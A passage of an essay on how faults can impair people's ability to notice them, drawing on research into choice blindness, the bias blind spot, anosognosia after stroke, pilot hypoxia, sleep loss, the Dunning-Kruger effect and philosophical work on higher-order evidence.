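Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces and added a long interview. Thirty students each made fifteen choices, three of which the experimenter switched. After one of the switched choices, the experimenter placed the photograph face down and spent between 17 and 45 minutes helping the student recall the moment of choosing. She asked what had happened first, where the student had looked and how the decision had come about. She never asked why, because that question prompts people to justify a choice instead of describing it.

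After such an interview, the students detected 20 of 25 switches, either when they turned the photograph over or later, when the experimenter questioned them about the trick. Without the interview, they detected 16 of 48. With the interview, they also gave much fuller accounts of how they had chosen, for example by holding one face in mind and laying it over the other like a tracing.

The result suggests that people can remember more about a choice than they report when briefly asked why they made it, but it doesn't show that they had found the causes of the choice. A student who spends half an hour recalling a face will find it easier to spot a different one, even if he has no idea what attracted him to the first. In the ordinary trials, students saw the substituted face before they could rehearse their memory of the original. The interviewer also knew which photographs she had switched.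 Petitmengin and colleagues considered withholding this information from her but decided to stay close to the original method, and they checked the transcripts to make sure she had not suggested what the faces looked like. An interview of the same length about something else would have helped separate the effect of the questions from that of the delay, and a group that simply rehearsed the face would have tested whether memory alone explains the result.

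The method is still useful for investigating a fault. An engineer who asks an operator what she saw and did, moment by moment, may learn of a warning light that she would not have mentioned if asked why the machine failed. The engineer can then work out the cause by other means.

### Looking inward for bias

People can also mistakenly search their thoughts for a cause that leaves no trace there. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to see bias in others' judgements but not in their own. In surveys they published in 2002, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. University students might really be less biased than the average American, but they can't on average be less biased than their classmates.

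In another of the 2002 studies, participants rated themselves on desirable qualities, and most placed themselves above average. After reading a description of the bias that leads people to do this, most of those who had rated themselves above average still insisted that their ratings were accurate. In a later survey of more than 600 US residents by Irene Scopelliti, Carey Morewedge and colleagues, more than 85% thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one thought of themselves as more biased. People who did well on tests of decision-making were no less prone to the blind spot than those who did badly, so someone's belief that they are unusually unbiased is little indication of how well they make decisions.

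Pronin attributes the blind spot to what she calls the introspection illusion. People judge whether someone else is biased by looking at what that person does, but they judge themselves by looking inward for a biased motive. Because bias mostly works without the person's awareness, they find no such motive and conclude that they are unbiased. Like Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge, this search is likely to give the same reassuring result whether or not anything is wrong.

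In 2007 Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested whether people would trust this kind of search when somebody else did it. They recorded participants thinking aloud about whether bias had affected one of their answers, then played the recordings to other people. The speakers convinced themselves that they were probably unbiased, but the recordings did not convince the listeners.

A wish to think well of oneself could also produce the blind spot, and both explanations may be true. But if Pronin is right, honest effort won't remove the blind spot, because a person who searches his thoughts more carefully still won't find the bias there. A teacher who wonders whether neat handwriting sways her marks would do better to mark the same essays again from typed copies.

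### What people can report

People can usually say what they are thinking about, what they want and whether they are in pain, and none of this research shows that they are generally ignorant of their own minds. A doctor therefore has good reason to believe a patient who says his chest hurts, but also to examine him before accepting his explanation that he has pulled a muscle.

Schwitzgebel doubts that people are reliable even about their current experience. Many people believe they see a wide area clearly at any moment. If they look straight ahead while someone slowly brings a playing card in from the side, they are often surprised by how close to the centre it has to come before they can name it. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, his wife tells him he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely looks inward, finds no anger and denies it, but thinks she may read his face better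 than he can read his own mind.

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt later tried to find out how far to trust one person's reports. A woman they call Melanie carried a device that beeped at random times, and she noted what she had been thinking and feeling just before each beep. They then questioned her closely about her notes. Hurlburt came away optimistic about what such reports can establish, but Schwitzgebel remained pessimistic. Nobody had a separate record of Melanie's experience to compare with her notes, whereas the experimenter in the card trick knew which face the participant had chosen and could tell when an answer was wrong.

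## Faults that also damage the ability to notice them

Shared damage occurs when one cause harms both a function and the monitor that should reveal the harm. The shoppers who overlooked the position of the stockings, by contrast, had nothing wrong with them. A power cut that stops a freezer will also stop a temperature alarm plugged into the same socket, though the owner may notice that the alarm's light is off. But a person whose self-monitoring has failed still answers when asked how he is, and he may sound just like a healthy person.

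### What an all-clear is worth

Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 have a certain fault, and everyone's internal monitor still works, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The monitors would detect the fault in 180 of the 200 people who have it and miss it in the other 20. They would also give an all-clear to 720 of the 800 people without the fault. Of the 740 people with an all-clear, 20 would therefore have the fault, so an all-clear would lower the chance of a fault from 20% to about 3%.

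Now suppose the fault disables the monitor in 150 of the 200 people who have it. Those 150 report a fault at the same 10% rate as people without the fault, so 15 of them report it. The other 50 have working monitors, and 45 of them report it. That makes 60 reports from 200 faults, a sensitivity of 30%.

| People with the fault whose monitor it disables | Sensitivity | All-clears from people with the fault | All-clears from sound people | Chance of a fault after an all-clear |
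|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| Three quarters | 30% | 140 | 720 | 16% |
| All | 10% | 180 | 720 | 20% |

In the last row, an all-clear leaves the chance of a fault exactly where it started.

Asking everyone a second time would hardly help. If the fault disables the monitor in three quarters of the people who have it, the chance that someone has the fault falls only from 16.3% after one all-clear to 15.8% after two. Nearly all the faults that remain hidden are in people whose monitors have stopped working, and these people give much the same answer each time. If the fault never affected the monitor, and people's errors on the two occasions were independent, the chance after two all-clears would be about 0.3%.

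Tests on healthy people can't reveal the problem either, because the specificity is 90% in every row. A simulated fault would also give a misleading result if it left the monitor intact, since the monitor would detect it 90% of the time. Measuring the true sensitivity requires questioning people who are known to have the fault. Neurologists can do this with paralysis, because anyone at the bedside can see whether an arm moves.

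### Patients who don't know that they are paralysed

In 1914 the French neurologist Joseph Babinski described two patients who had lost the use of their left limbs after a stroke in the right half of the brain. They seemed unaware of their paralysis, and he named this unawareness anosognosia. A patient with anosognosia for hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) may say she can raise her arm or climb the stairs. When asked to clap, she may move one hand and insist she has clapped.

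Doctors often grade unawareness of paralysis from 0 to 3, on a scale that Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, trace to 1986. A patient scores 0 if she mentions the paralysis when asked about her health in general, and 1 if she mentions it only when asked about the strength of her limbs. She scores 2 if she admits it only after the doctor demonstrates it, and 3 if she never does. A score of 1 is ambiguous because a patient who knows her arm is paralysed may not mention it at first if she is more worried about pain. Repeating the interview can teach patients the answer the doctor expects, which makes them look more aware than they are.

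Estimates of the condition's prevalence therefore vary widely. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) gives a range of 13% to 58% for patients with damage to the right hemisphere. The range falls to between 10% and 32% when researchers exclude patients who acknowledge the paralysis as soon as they are asked about it. Estimates also depend on when researchers test patients, since many recover their awareness within weeks.

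Most people would notice at once if an arm failed to move, and the comparator account tries to explain how. When the brain sends a command to move, it also predicts how the movement should feel and look. It then compares this prediction with signals from the limb and the eyes, and a mismatch makes the person aware that something has gone wrong. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010), in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, reviewed experiments on the proposal that anosognosia comes from a breakdown in this comparison. A patient who can still intend and predict a movement but can no longer detect the mismatch may mistake the movement she expected for one that happened.

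A drawing task supports part of this account. Researchers asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the healthy hand while drawing circles with the paralysed one. The paralysed hand drew nothing, but the healthy hand's lines bulged into ovals. According to Beccherle and colleagues, the imagined circles had interfered with the lines, so the patients could evidently still plan a movement for the paralysed hand.

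In *Shared cortical anatomy for motor awareness and motor control* (2005), Berti, Bottini and colleagues mapped the brain lesions of patients with right-hemisphere damage who insisted they could move their paralysed limbs. The denial was associated with damage to areas that help to program movements, particularly in the premotor cortex, and to areas that process sensations from the body. Berti and colleagues suggested that the brain may monitor a movement with the same network that produces it. Berti told the journalist Blakeslee, in *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem*, that a related region, the supplementary motor area, was less damaged or intact in these patients. That would fit the comparator account if the spared region lets patients go on forming intentions to move.

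If one network both produces movement and monitors it, any injury large enough to stop the movement is likely to harm the monitoring too. But a stroke destroys whatever tissue loses its blood supply, so it could also damage a separate monitor that happens to lie nearby. Lesion maps can't easily distinguish these possibilities. Beccherle and colleagues also describe general agreement that the condition involves a network that extends beyond the premotor cortex and includes regions that deal with emotion and attention.

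Other functions show that a monitor can be at least partly separate from what it monitors. Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, cites experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex lowered people's metacognitive accuracy (how accurately they judged their own performance) without making them worse at the task itself. Some patients with early Alzheimer's disease show the reverse, judging their memory fairly accurately even though it is getting worse.

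Anosognosia can also be selective. A patient with several disabilities may be unaware of one and fully aware of the rest. In *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia*, Gainotti (2026) takes this as a sign that different functions have their own monitors. A patient who openly acknowledges her poor eyesight may therefore still be wrong about her arm.

### Denial, numbness and neglect

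Babinski suspected that some patients had a motive for not knowing they were paralyzed, because they had feared paralysis for years yet seemed unconcerned once it came. Later psychiatrists treated anosognosia as a way of coping with an unbearable loss. Patients often admit to minor problems while making implausible excuses for the paralyzed arm, and some who deny the paralysis behave as if they knew about it. Criticizing patients' movements has improved their awareness, whereas praise has not, although hearing that they have failed also gives patients some information.

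Before some epilepsy operations, doctors inject a barbiturate into an artery that supplies one hemisphere of the brain, which briefly weakens the opposite side of the body. In one study that Simioni and colleagues describe, all eight patients remembered the weakness after an injection on the left, and none did after an injection on the right. A motive to deny the weakness doesn't explain this difference by itself, because a patient has as much reason to deny a weak right arm as a weak left one. Defenders of the motivational account reply that damage to the right hemisphere may impair the regulation of emotion, so that patients find bad news harder to bear.

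Strokes that paralyse a limb often numb it too, so a patient may be unable to feel that her arm hasn't moved. She could still look at it, unless she also has neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space that is common after right-hemisphere damage. But Gainotti cites evidence that patients with neglect still deny the weakness when an examiner moves the arm to their right, where they can attend to it. Numbness and neglect probably make the paralysis harder to discover but don't fully explain why a patient keeps denying it when she can see that her arm isn't moving.

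Researchers also disagree about whether the right hemisphere has a special role in self-awareness. Damage to the left hemisphere often affects language, and a patient who can't speak can't deny a disability in an interview. A test with drawings reduces this problem. Patients mark on a scale how well they could do pictured actions that need two hands or two legs, and researchers compare the marks with a carer's. When one team gave both tests to patients with left-sided damage, it had to exclude 22 of 42 from the interview and found anosognosia in 10% of the rest. With the drawings, it excluded only 12 and found the condition in 40% of the rest. Later barbiturate studies also found a smaller difference between the hemispheres. In one, 94% of patients showed unawareness after right-sided injections and 86% after left-sided ones. In another, the rate was 66% for both.

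Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, accepts that the right hemisphere matters more but doubts that it is the seat of self-awareness. If it were, he argues, patients with right-hemisphere damage should be especially unaware of losses that concern their own bodies. He found instead that they were unaware of neglect more often than of paralysis, and suggests that the right hemisphere works more automatically and less consciously than the left. He compared only seven studies of unawareness of neglect with fifteen of unawareness of paralysis, and their patients and methods differed considerably.

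### Seeing the paralysis from outside

In 2009 the psychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues reported that a woman with severe anosognosia regained awareness of her paralysis after watching a video of herself. Imperfect Cognitions' *another perspective on anosognosia* (2014) describes the recovery as total and permanent.

The comparator account suggests why a video might succeed where a direct look at the arm fails. A patient trying to lift her arm expects it to rise, and that expectation may override what she sees. When she watches the recording, she isn't trying to move, so she has no new expectation to mislead her. She also sees herself much as she would see another patient. Gainotti similarly suggests that watching from a third-person viewpoint bypasses the damaged monitoring. If so, the woman could still interpret evidence about paralysis, and the stroke had mainly affected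 how she obtained it.

A single case can't establish this, because anosognosia often clears up within days or weeks without treatment. It also fluctuates, so a patient may describe her condition correctly and be unaware of it again moments later. Nobody can know how the woman would have fared without the video, and separating its effect from natural recovery would require comparing similar patients who did and didn't watch one. Gainotti does discuss a review of treatments that offers some support, since it linked self-observation and error correction to more lasting improvement than treatments aimed at neglect.

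Gainotti mentions a man who came to understand his paralysis better through video feedback, but found this so distressing that after several sessions he tried to avoid any more. His reaction fits the view that unawareness can protect a patient from distress, but it would be natural in anyone who had just learned that half his body was paralysed.

### Running short of oxygen

Even in a healthy person, a temporary fault can impair the ability to notice it. Pilots can develop hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body, when a cabin loses pressure or a mask leaks. Hypoxia impairs attention, memory and judgement, and can also cause euphoria. Shaw, Cabre and Gant (2021), in *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation*, explain that it also makes people less able to notice their own mental impairment. A pilot who loses his oxygen supply at 25,000 feet has about three to five minutes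 before he can no longer act effectively.

Shaw and colleagues cite a flight simulator experiment in which 37% of participants misjudged whether they were hypoxic. The figure combines two errors. More than 20% didn't begin emergency procedures when they were hypoxic, and 17% began them when they were not. Only the first error could result from hypoxia impairing the ability to notice it, because those who raised a false alarm had enough oxygen at the time.

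In *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure*, Hanakova, Socha and colleagues (2026) tested 23 people in Prague, most of them pilots and none with formal training in recognising hypoxia. Each breathed ordinary air through a mask for fifteen minutes and then, after a break, breathed a mixture with 9% oxygen for fifteen minutes, equivalent to an altitude of about 6,200 metres. They weren't told which session was which. Every two minutes they rated, from 1 to 10, how they felt, how well they were concentrating and how comfortable their breathing was.

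All three ratings were lower with less oxygen. The breathing rating fell the most, by a median of 1.3 points, and was the only one that got steadily worse compared with the control session. Scores did not change detectably on two mental tests, which involved naming the colour of a word that spelled a different colour and recognising rotated shapes. Thirteen of the 23 people (56.5%) said they were hypoxic during the low-oxygen session, but five (21.7%) said so while breathing ordinary air, including four who said it in both sessions.

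Treated as a diagnostic test, these reports had a sensitivity of 56.5% and a specificity of 78.3%. If a pilot had a 20% chance of being hypoxic, his report that he was not would lower that chance to about 12%. This is useful, but a monitor with 90% sensitivity and specificity would lower it to 3%.

The experiment doesn't show that hypoxia damaged anyone's self-monitoring, because it found no decline in performance for participants to overlook. Their feelings changed while their scores held up, which is roughly the opposite of anosognosia. But everyone did the low-oxygen session second, and completed about fifteen more colour trials on average than in the first, so practice may have hidden a decline. Knowing they might be given too little oxygen could also have led them to search for symptoms. The people with the lowest blood oxygen didn't report the worst breathing, so discomfort was at best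 a sign that something was wrong and a poor guide to how serious it was.

### Learning the signs beforehand

Air forces try to prepare crews for hypoxia by deliberately inducing it, in a pressure chamber or with a breathing device. Trainees learn their own symptoms while a medical team watches, and practise the emergency drill. A person's most prominent symptoms tend to stay the same for four or five years, according to Shaw and colleagues. Earlier exposure doesn't seem to extend how long a person can act effectively while hypoxic, so any benefit must come from recognising the danger sooner or responding better.

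Chiang, Tu and colleagues surveyed 341 military aircrew in Taiwan for *Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms* (2021). Of the 46 who had experienced hypoxia in flight, about two thirds had recognised it from symptoms they remembered from chamber training. Chiang and colleagues also cite United States Air Force records of 656 people involved in hypoxia incidents. Of the 606 who had trained in a chamber, 3.8% lost consciousness, compared with 94% of the 50 who hadn't.

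Training may not explain the whole contrast, because nobody assigned people to it at random and the two groups may have differed in their duties and equipment. Incidents that no one noticed would also be missing from the records unless they had obvious consequences. If an untrained person's hypoxia came to light mainly when he collapsed, the 94% would be much too high. The Taiwanese survey has a similar gap, because a pilot who never realised he was hypoxic couldn't report it.

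Shaw and colleagues say that nobody has yet systematically evaluated hypoxia training. In one study they cite, 64% of participants recognised hypoxia faster at a later session about 2.4 years after the first, but the study had no untrained comparison group. They also note that some people misremember their symptoms.

The ability to recognize a symptom learned beforehand probably still escapes some of the damage. The urge to breathe harder begins with sensors in the neck arteries that respond to falling oxygen, so the fault itself produces the signal. The pilot also did the difficult reasoning on the ground, when he had plenty of oxygen and an instructor could confirm the cause. In the air he only has to notice a familiar hot flush or a change in his breathing and put on his mask, without judging how well he is thinking.

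Evidence about which abilities fail first supports this division of labour. Blood oxygen saturation at sea level is usually 97% to 99%. Shaw and colleagues report that complex or unfamiliar tasks may suffer when it is between 70% and 90%, while simple ones such as naming or sorting cards may hold up until it falls below 65%. Recognising a rehearsed symptom is presumably closer to naming a card than to assessing one's own judgement. A stroke patient has no rehearsed symptom to recognise, because nobody could have taught her beforehand how her own anosognosia would feel.

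The protection is incomplete. A pilot absorbed in a difficult task may not notice the symptom, euphoria may remove his sense of urgency, and severe hypoxia can knock him out before he can act. Overbreathing from anxiety also feels much like hypoxia. Shaw and colleagues therefore advise crews to suspect hypoxia whenever they feel abnormal at high altitude. This will cause false alarms, but putting on a mask unnecessarily is far less dangerous than leaving it off when he needs it.

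A fifth of the aircrew in Chiang and colleagues' survey discovered their hypoxia while checking the oxygen system. A crew member who makes this check on a fixed schedule can find a loose hose before feeling any symptoms.

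## Faults that change the standard of comparison

An observer assessing how well it is working has no printed marks to read, as on an oxygen gauge, so it has to compare its present state with its own idea of normal. Its self-report has a shifted standard when it can tell what state it is in but judges that state by the wrong norm. The fault may have moved the norm, as in a man who drives home after four drinks every Friday and rates his driving as normal, or the observer may never have had a sound norm.

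### Two weeks of short nights

*The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003) tested whether people can get used to sleeping too little. Of 48 healthy adults kept in a laboratory, some spent eight, six or four hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and the rest went without sleep for three nights. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes the main test, which the short sleepers took every two hours while awake. The ten-minute test measured how quickly they responded to a signal, and any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

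People who had six or four hours in bed kept getting worse at every task as the days went by, and the four-hour group declined most. Their sleepiness ratings rose after the first short nights but only a little after that, and the ratings didn't reliably distinguish the two groups. In *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the scheduling company Soon puts the total rise at about one point on a standard sleepiness scale, compared with more than two points after three days without sleep. Soon also reports that two weeks of six-hour nights produced as many lapses as one night with no sleep.

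Van Dongen and colleagues concluded that people were largely unaware of their growing impairment. A shifted standard would explain this, because someone who has felt tired for ten days may start to rate that tiredness as ordinary. But people rated their sleepiness, and those ratings don't show how well they thought they were performing. *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021) excludes studies of this kind for that reason.

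The ratings may have been accurate. Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges recorded slow brain waves, which researchers use as a marker of sleepiness. These waves did not rise further in the groups that slept less, though they recorded only 18 people. If sleepiness had levelled off while performance kept falling, the sleepers' standard of comparison was sound and they couldn't feel the impairment, just as the drinkers couldn't feel a delay of 26 milliseconds.

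*Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance* (Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues, 2016) compared alertness ratings with performance session by session. Seventeen people lived for about three weeks without clocks or daylight, on "days" of almost 43 hours. Nine of them had the equivalent of 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours. Participants marked how alert they felt on a line later scored from 0 to 100, and took the same kind of reaction test.

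The short sleepers noticed a change. Their average alertness rating fell from 81 in the first week to 53 in the third, while their average reaction time rose from 369 to 1,511 milliseconds. But at similar ratings, they reacted more slowly than people with enough time in bed. When ratings were in the most alert fifth, reaction times averaged 447 milliseconds in the short sleepers and 304 in the other group. In the least alert fifth, the averages were 2,592 and 574.

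A shift in the standard would produce this pattern, but the groups were small and contained different people, and reaction times in the short-sleeping group varied greatly. The line was also labeled only "Sleepy" and "Alert" at its ends, so two people could mark the same place and mean different things.

A high alertness rating did not reliably mean that a person would avoid lapses. About 73% of test sessions contained at least one lapse, and the figure was still 56% when people felt most alert. Predictions improved when Bermudez and colleagues added the time on the person's body clock, the hours since waking and the total sleep lost. A person can work out the last two with a sleep diary and a watch.

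### A single sleepless night

For *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (2025), Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues randomly assigned 182 volunteers either to stay awake for a night or to sleep normally. On three occasions the next day, the volunteers took five short tests of attention, memory and mental speed, and after each test they rated how well they had done on a scale from 1 to 9.

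The sleepless group rated themselves lower, with 51% of their ratings at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group. They had also done somewhat worse on most of the tests, so as a group they were right to be less confident. Individuals were much less accurate. Among people who scored above or below the median, the sleepless rated themselves on the correct side of it 55% of the time and the rested 59%, when guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

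One bad night therefore seems to have done little harm to people's ability to place themselves relative to others. But Sundelin and colleagues point out that even the rested group was so close to chance that a real effect could be hidden. They also couldn't tell which standard anyone had used. A sleepless person might give himself a 3 because he had done badly by his usual standard, or a 7 because he had done well for someone who had been up all night. The results were almost the same when they compared people with the whole sample and with their own group, but this doesn't show which comparison the volunteers had in mind.

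People who have missed a night's sleep know it, and most expect to perform worse. Boardman and colleagues' review of 28 studies found that sleep loss had no consistent effect on how accurately people judged their performance. In the studies where sleep loss did change people's estimates, it made them more cautious on nine of 14 tasks. People may have noticed that they were doing worse, or they may just have assumed that they would. Such an assumption can be correct without helping a person tell how badly sleep loss has affected them.

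In *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024) later tested whether people noticed their individual mistakes. They gave the same task to 14 people under total sleep deprivation and to 27 others under sleep restriction. A sleepless night had no detectable effect on how many errors people noticed. Sleep restriction, which lasted three nights according to Sundelin and colleagues, made people notice fewer of their errors and take longer to notice them.

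This looks like evidence that people notice the effects of short nights less than those of a night with no sleep, but a study of 14 people could miss a real effect. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a review of brain recordings, reports that sleep deprivation often weakens the brain's response to errors. Failing to notice a mistake also suggests impaired monitoring more than a shifted standard, because the person never registers the mistake he is supposed to judge. Sleep restriction may cause both problems, but it doesn't always leave people unaware. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, participants who had slept too little said they had tried harder on an attention test, and correctly reported that they had done worse.

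### Why a gradual loss may be harder to notice

Suppose a clerk's work slows by 1% a day, and she notices a change only when it reaches 5%. She will notice on the sixth day if she compares her speed with what it was when she was fully rested. If she compares each day only with the day before, she will never notice, although she will be about 13% slower after two weeks. The day before is a good standard after one sleepless night, because she was well then, but after ten short nights she was almost as slow the day before as she is now. Institutions can drift in the same way when each tolerated breach of a rule becomes the baseline for the next, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

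A sudden loss also begins at an identifiable time. Someone who was up all night can easily explain a bad morning and has a reason to look out for mistakes, but someone who has slept six hours a night since changing jobs may blame the job or his age.

The sleep experiments fit this account but don't establish it. When Van Dongen and colleagues abruptly cut people's sleep, sleepiness ratings rose and then levelled off. This could be because people noticed the change and then got used to it, or because the feeling itself levelled off. It is also not certain that performance keeps falling. In another 2003 experiment, by Gregory Belenky and colleagues and described by Soon, people who had five or seven hours in bed slowed down and then seemed to settle at the lower level. A better test would bring two groups to the same number of lapses, one in a single night and the other over two weeks, and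 ask both to rate their performance against a recording of their own rested results.

Researchers can sometimes detect a changed standard by asking people to rate again how they were in the past. In 1979 the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues described a United States Air Force workshop meant to make participants less dogmatic. Judging by the participants' self-ratings before and after, it had made them more dogmatic. In interviews, they explained that they had learned in the workshop how dogmatic they had been all along. Their standard for dogmatism had changed between the two ratings, so the difference between the ratings was not a useful measure of change.

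### People who never had the standard

The participants in Howard's workshop had started with a poor standard and acquired a better one. Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that people who are bad at something often lack the standard they need to judge their own work, because they are bad at it. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will make mistakes and fail to notice them when he rereads his work. Stone's philosophy students, who could not tell an intelligent comment from a foolish one, had the same difficulty judging their own comments.

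Kruger and Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, logic and grammar, and asked them to rank themselves against their fellow students. The humour test compared their ratings of jokes with those of professional comedians. Across the studies, students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. The best students underestimated themselves. In the grammar study, the top quarter scored at the 89th percentile and placed their ability at the 72nd.

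Several weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited the top and bottom quarters back to mark papers by other students, and then asked them to rank themselves again. The best students had assumed that other people found the test as easy as they did, and they raised their estimates after seeing the other papers. The worst students saw better work than their own but did not lower their estimates, presumably because they couldn't tell that it was better.

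In another experiment, some students had a short lesson in logic after taking a logic test. Those who had done badly then judged their earlier answers more accurately. The answers were the same, so the lesson must have changed how the students assessed them. The lesson also made them better at logic, so it helped them recognize their weakness partly by removing it.

### How much of the pattern is statistical

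Critics replied that the original graph would look much the same if good and bad performers had equal insight. One reason is regression to the mean. Some people land in the bottom quarter through bad luck on the day, and their self-estimates, which reflect how they usually do, will be higher than their scores. Another is that most people think they are better than average, which raises everyone's estimates and makes the errors at the bottom look larger than those at the top.

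The table shows the effect with invented figures, and everyone's self-estimate follows the same rule. Estimates average the 65th percentile, typically vary by 15 points, and have a correlation of 0.3 with test scores.

| Quarter of test-takers | Average actual percentile | Average self-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 59 |
| Second | 37.5 | 64 |
| Third | 62.5 | 66 |
| Top | 87.5 | 71 |

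Although everyone in the table has equal insight, the bottom quarter overrate themselves by about 47 points and the top quarter underrate themselves by about 17, which is close to what Kruger and Dunning found.

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this argument in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (2002). When they statistically removed either regression to the mean or the general tendency to feel above average from their own data, the lowest scorers' errors were no longer larger than the highest scorers'. Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman found in 2006 that on very hard tasks almost everyone guesses that they rank low, so the best performers misjudge their rank most.

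Dunning, Kruger and their colleagues replied in 2008 that correcting for unreliable tests reduced the overestimates but left most of them in place, and that offering money for accurate estimates didn't remove them. The correction accounts for bad luck on the day of the test, but neither result shows that poor performers have less insight than others. The pattern in the table would also appear if the test were perfect and everyone's self-knowledge were equally weak.

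Later researchers looked for patterns that would appear only if insight varied with ability. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski reasoned in 2020 that if less able people knew themselves less well, their self-estimates should scatter more widely, or the line relating estimates to scores should bend. They found neither in 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took an intelligence test. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, repeated the grammar and logic studies with several thousand people and compared mathematical models of how participants might have reached their estimates. A model in which poor performers were worse at telling whether each of their answers was right fit the data better.

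These results needn't conflict. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule can't use it to check a sentence, but people don't rate their general intelligence by checking individual answers. A lack of competence probably does keep people from noticing their errors in skills where doing the task and checking it take the same knowledge, but this explains less of Kruger and Dunning's famous graph than they supposed.

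### Self-ratings and measured ability

Whichever explanation is right, most people's ratings of their own ability are poor evidence about it. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses on subjects from school work to sport and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-rated and measured ability. If both follow a bell curve, self-ratings with that correlation would sort about 59% of people into the correct half for ability, the same figure Sundelin and colleagues found for rested volunteers. Self-ratings were more accurate when people rated a specific skill or a familiar task, perhaps because both give them a clearer standard.

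Professional training doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (2006), David Davis and colleagues reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' self-assessments and outside measures. Thirteen showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one. In several of the studies, the least skilled doctors assessed themselves least accurately, though the statistical objections to Kruger and Dunning's graph also apply to that finding.

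A doctor who can't say where he ranks among his colleagues may still know when he is unsure about the patient in front of him. Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr tested this kind of judgement with general-knowledge questions in *Knowing When to Look It Up* (2007). People's overall ratings of their knowledge predicted their scores poorly, but they hesitated longer over questions that they went on to get wrong, and were more likely to postpone those questions when allowed to. They only had to notice that an answer wasn't coming easily, which didn't require knowing how well anybody else would have done.

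## What to believe on learning that your own reasoning may be impaired

The people in Eva and Regehr's experiment could take their own hesitation as a warning. But when a wrong answer comes quickly and feels obvious, the only warning may be a fact about the person's condition, such as having drunk five beers. Philosophers have mostly used one example to discuss how much such a fact should lower someone's confidence in a conclusion he has already reached.

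The example comes from Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*. A pilot has done some tricky calculations in the air and is confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, which can spoil her reasoning while leaving it feeling perfectly sound. In fact she is unaffected and her sum is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* adds some figures. Her instrument readings make it 99% likely that she has enough fuel, but she knows that pilots doing such sums at that altitude get them right only half the time. (The 50% is invented, and the Prague volunteers' scores on two simple tests held up at low oxygen.)

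It would be reckless for the pilot to ignore her possible hypoxia and head out over the Pacific, which suggests that she should be less sure about the fuel. But hypoxia doesn't change how much fuel she has, and her readings support her conclusion as strongly as they did before she looked at the altimeter.

### How hypoxia differs from a red lamp

The altimeter gives the pilot higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she is reasoning. Her fuel gauge and maps give her first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether she can reach Hawaii. According to *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly introduced the term in 2005, in the debate about what people should believe when they disagree. If you and a friend do the same sum and get different answers, that is also higher-order evidence, because at least one of you has made a mistake.

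Suppose someone believes that a wall is red because it looks red, and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. He loses his reason for the belief, since a white wall would look red too. But he has no reason to think he reasoned badly, because the wall's appearance was a good reason to think it red until he knew about the lamp. If the pilot takes the altimeter seriously, however, she has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion.

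The news about the lamp matters to everyone judging the wall by its appearance, but the pilot's altitude matters only to her own reasoning. A colleague on the ground with the same readings could do the sum and be sure of the answer. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, thinks the force of higher-order evidence typically depends in this way on who is reasoning. Joshua DiPaolo adds that the lamp undermines only the belief that the wall is red, whereas hypoxia would cast doubt on any answer the pilot reached.

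Christensen argues that even a perfect reasoner must take evidence of her own impairment seriously. Someone whose logic is flawless could still get strong evidence that she had taken a drug that distorts reasoning. This evidence would be misleading, but good reasoners respect misleading evidence when they can't tell that it is misleading, so she may have to doubt her reasoning even though it is sound.

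### Three answers

Christensen, Elga, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa think that evidence of this kind should lower a person's confidence in her conclusion. Elga argues that the pilot has evidence that she broke her own rules for reasoning. She wouldn't trust a sum she knew she had done while muddled, so she should be wary of one she may well have done while muddled. Elga thinks this holds even though the pilot's sum was right.

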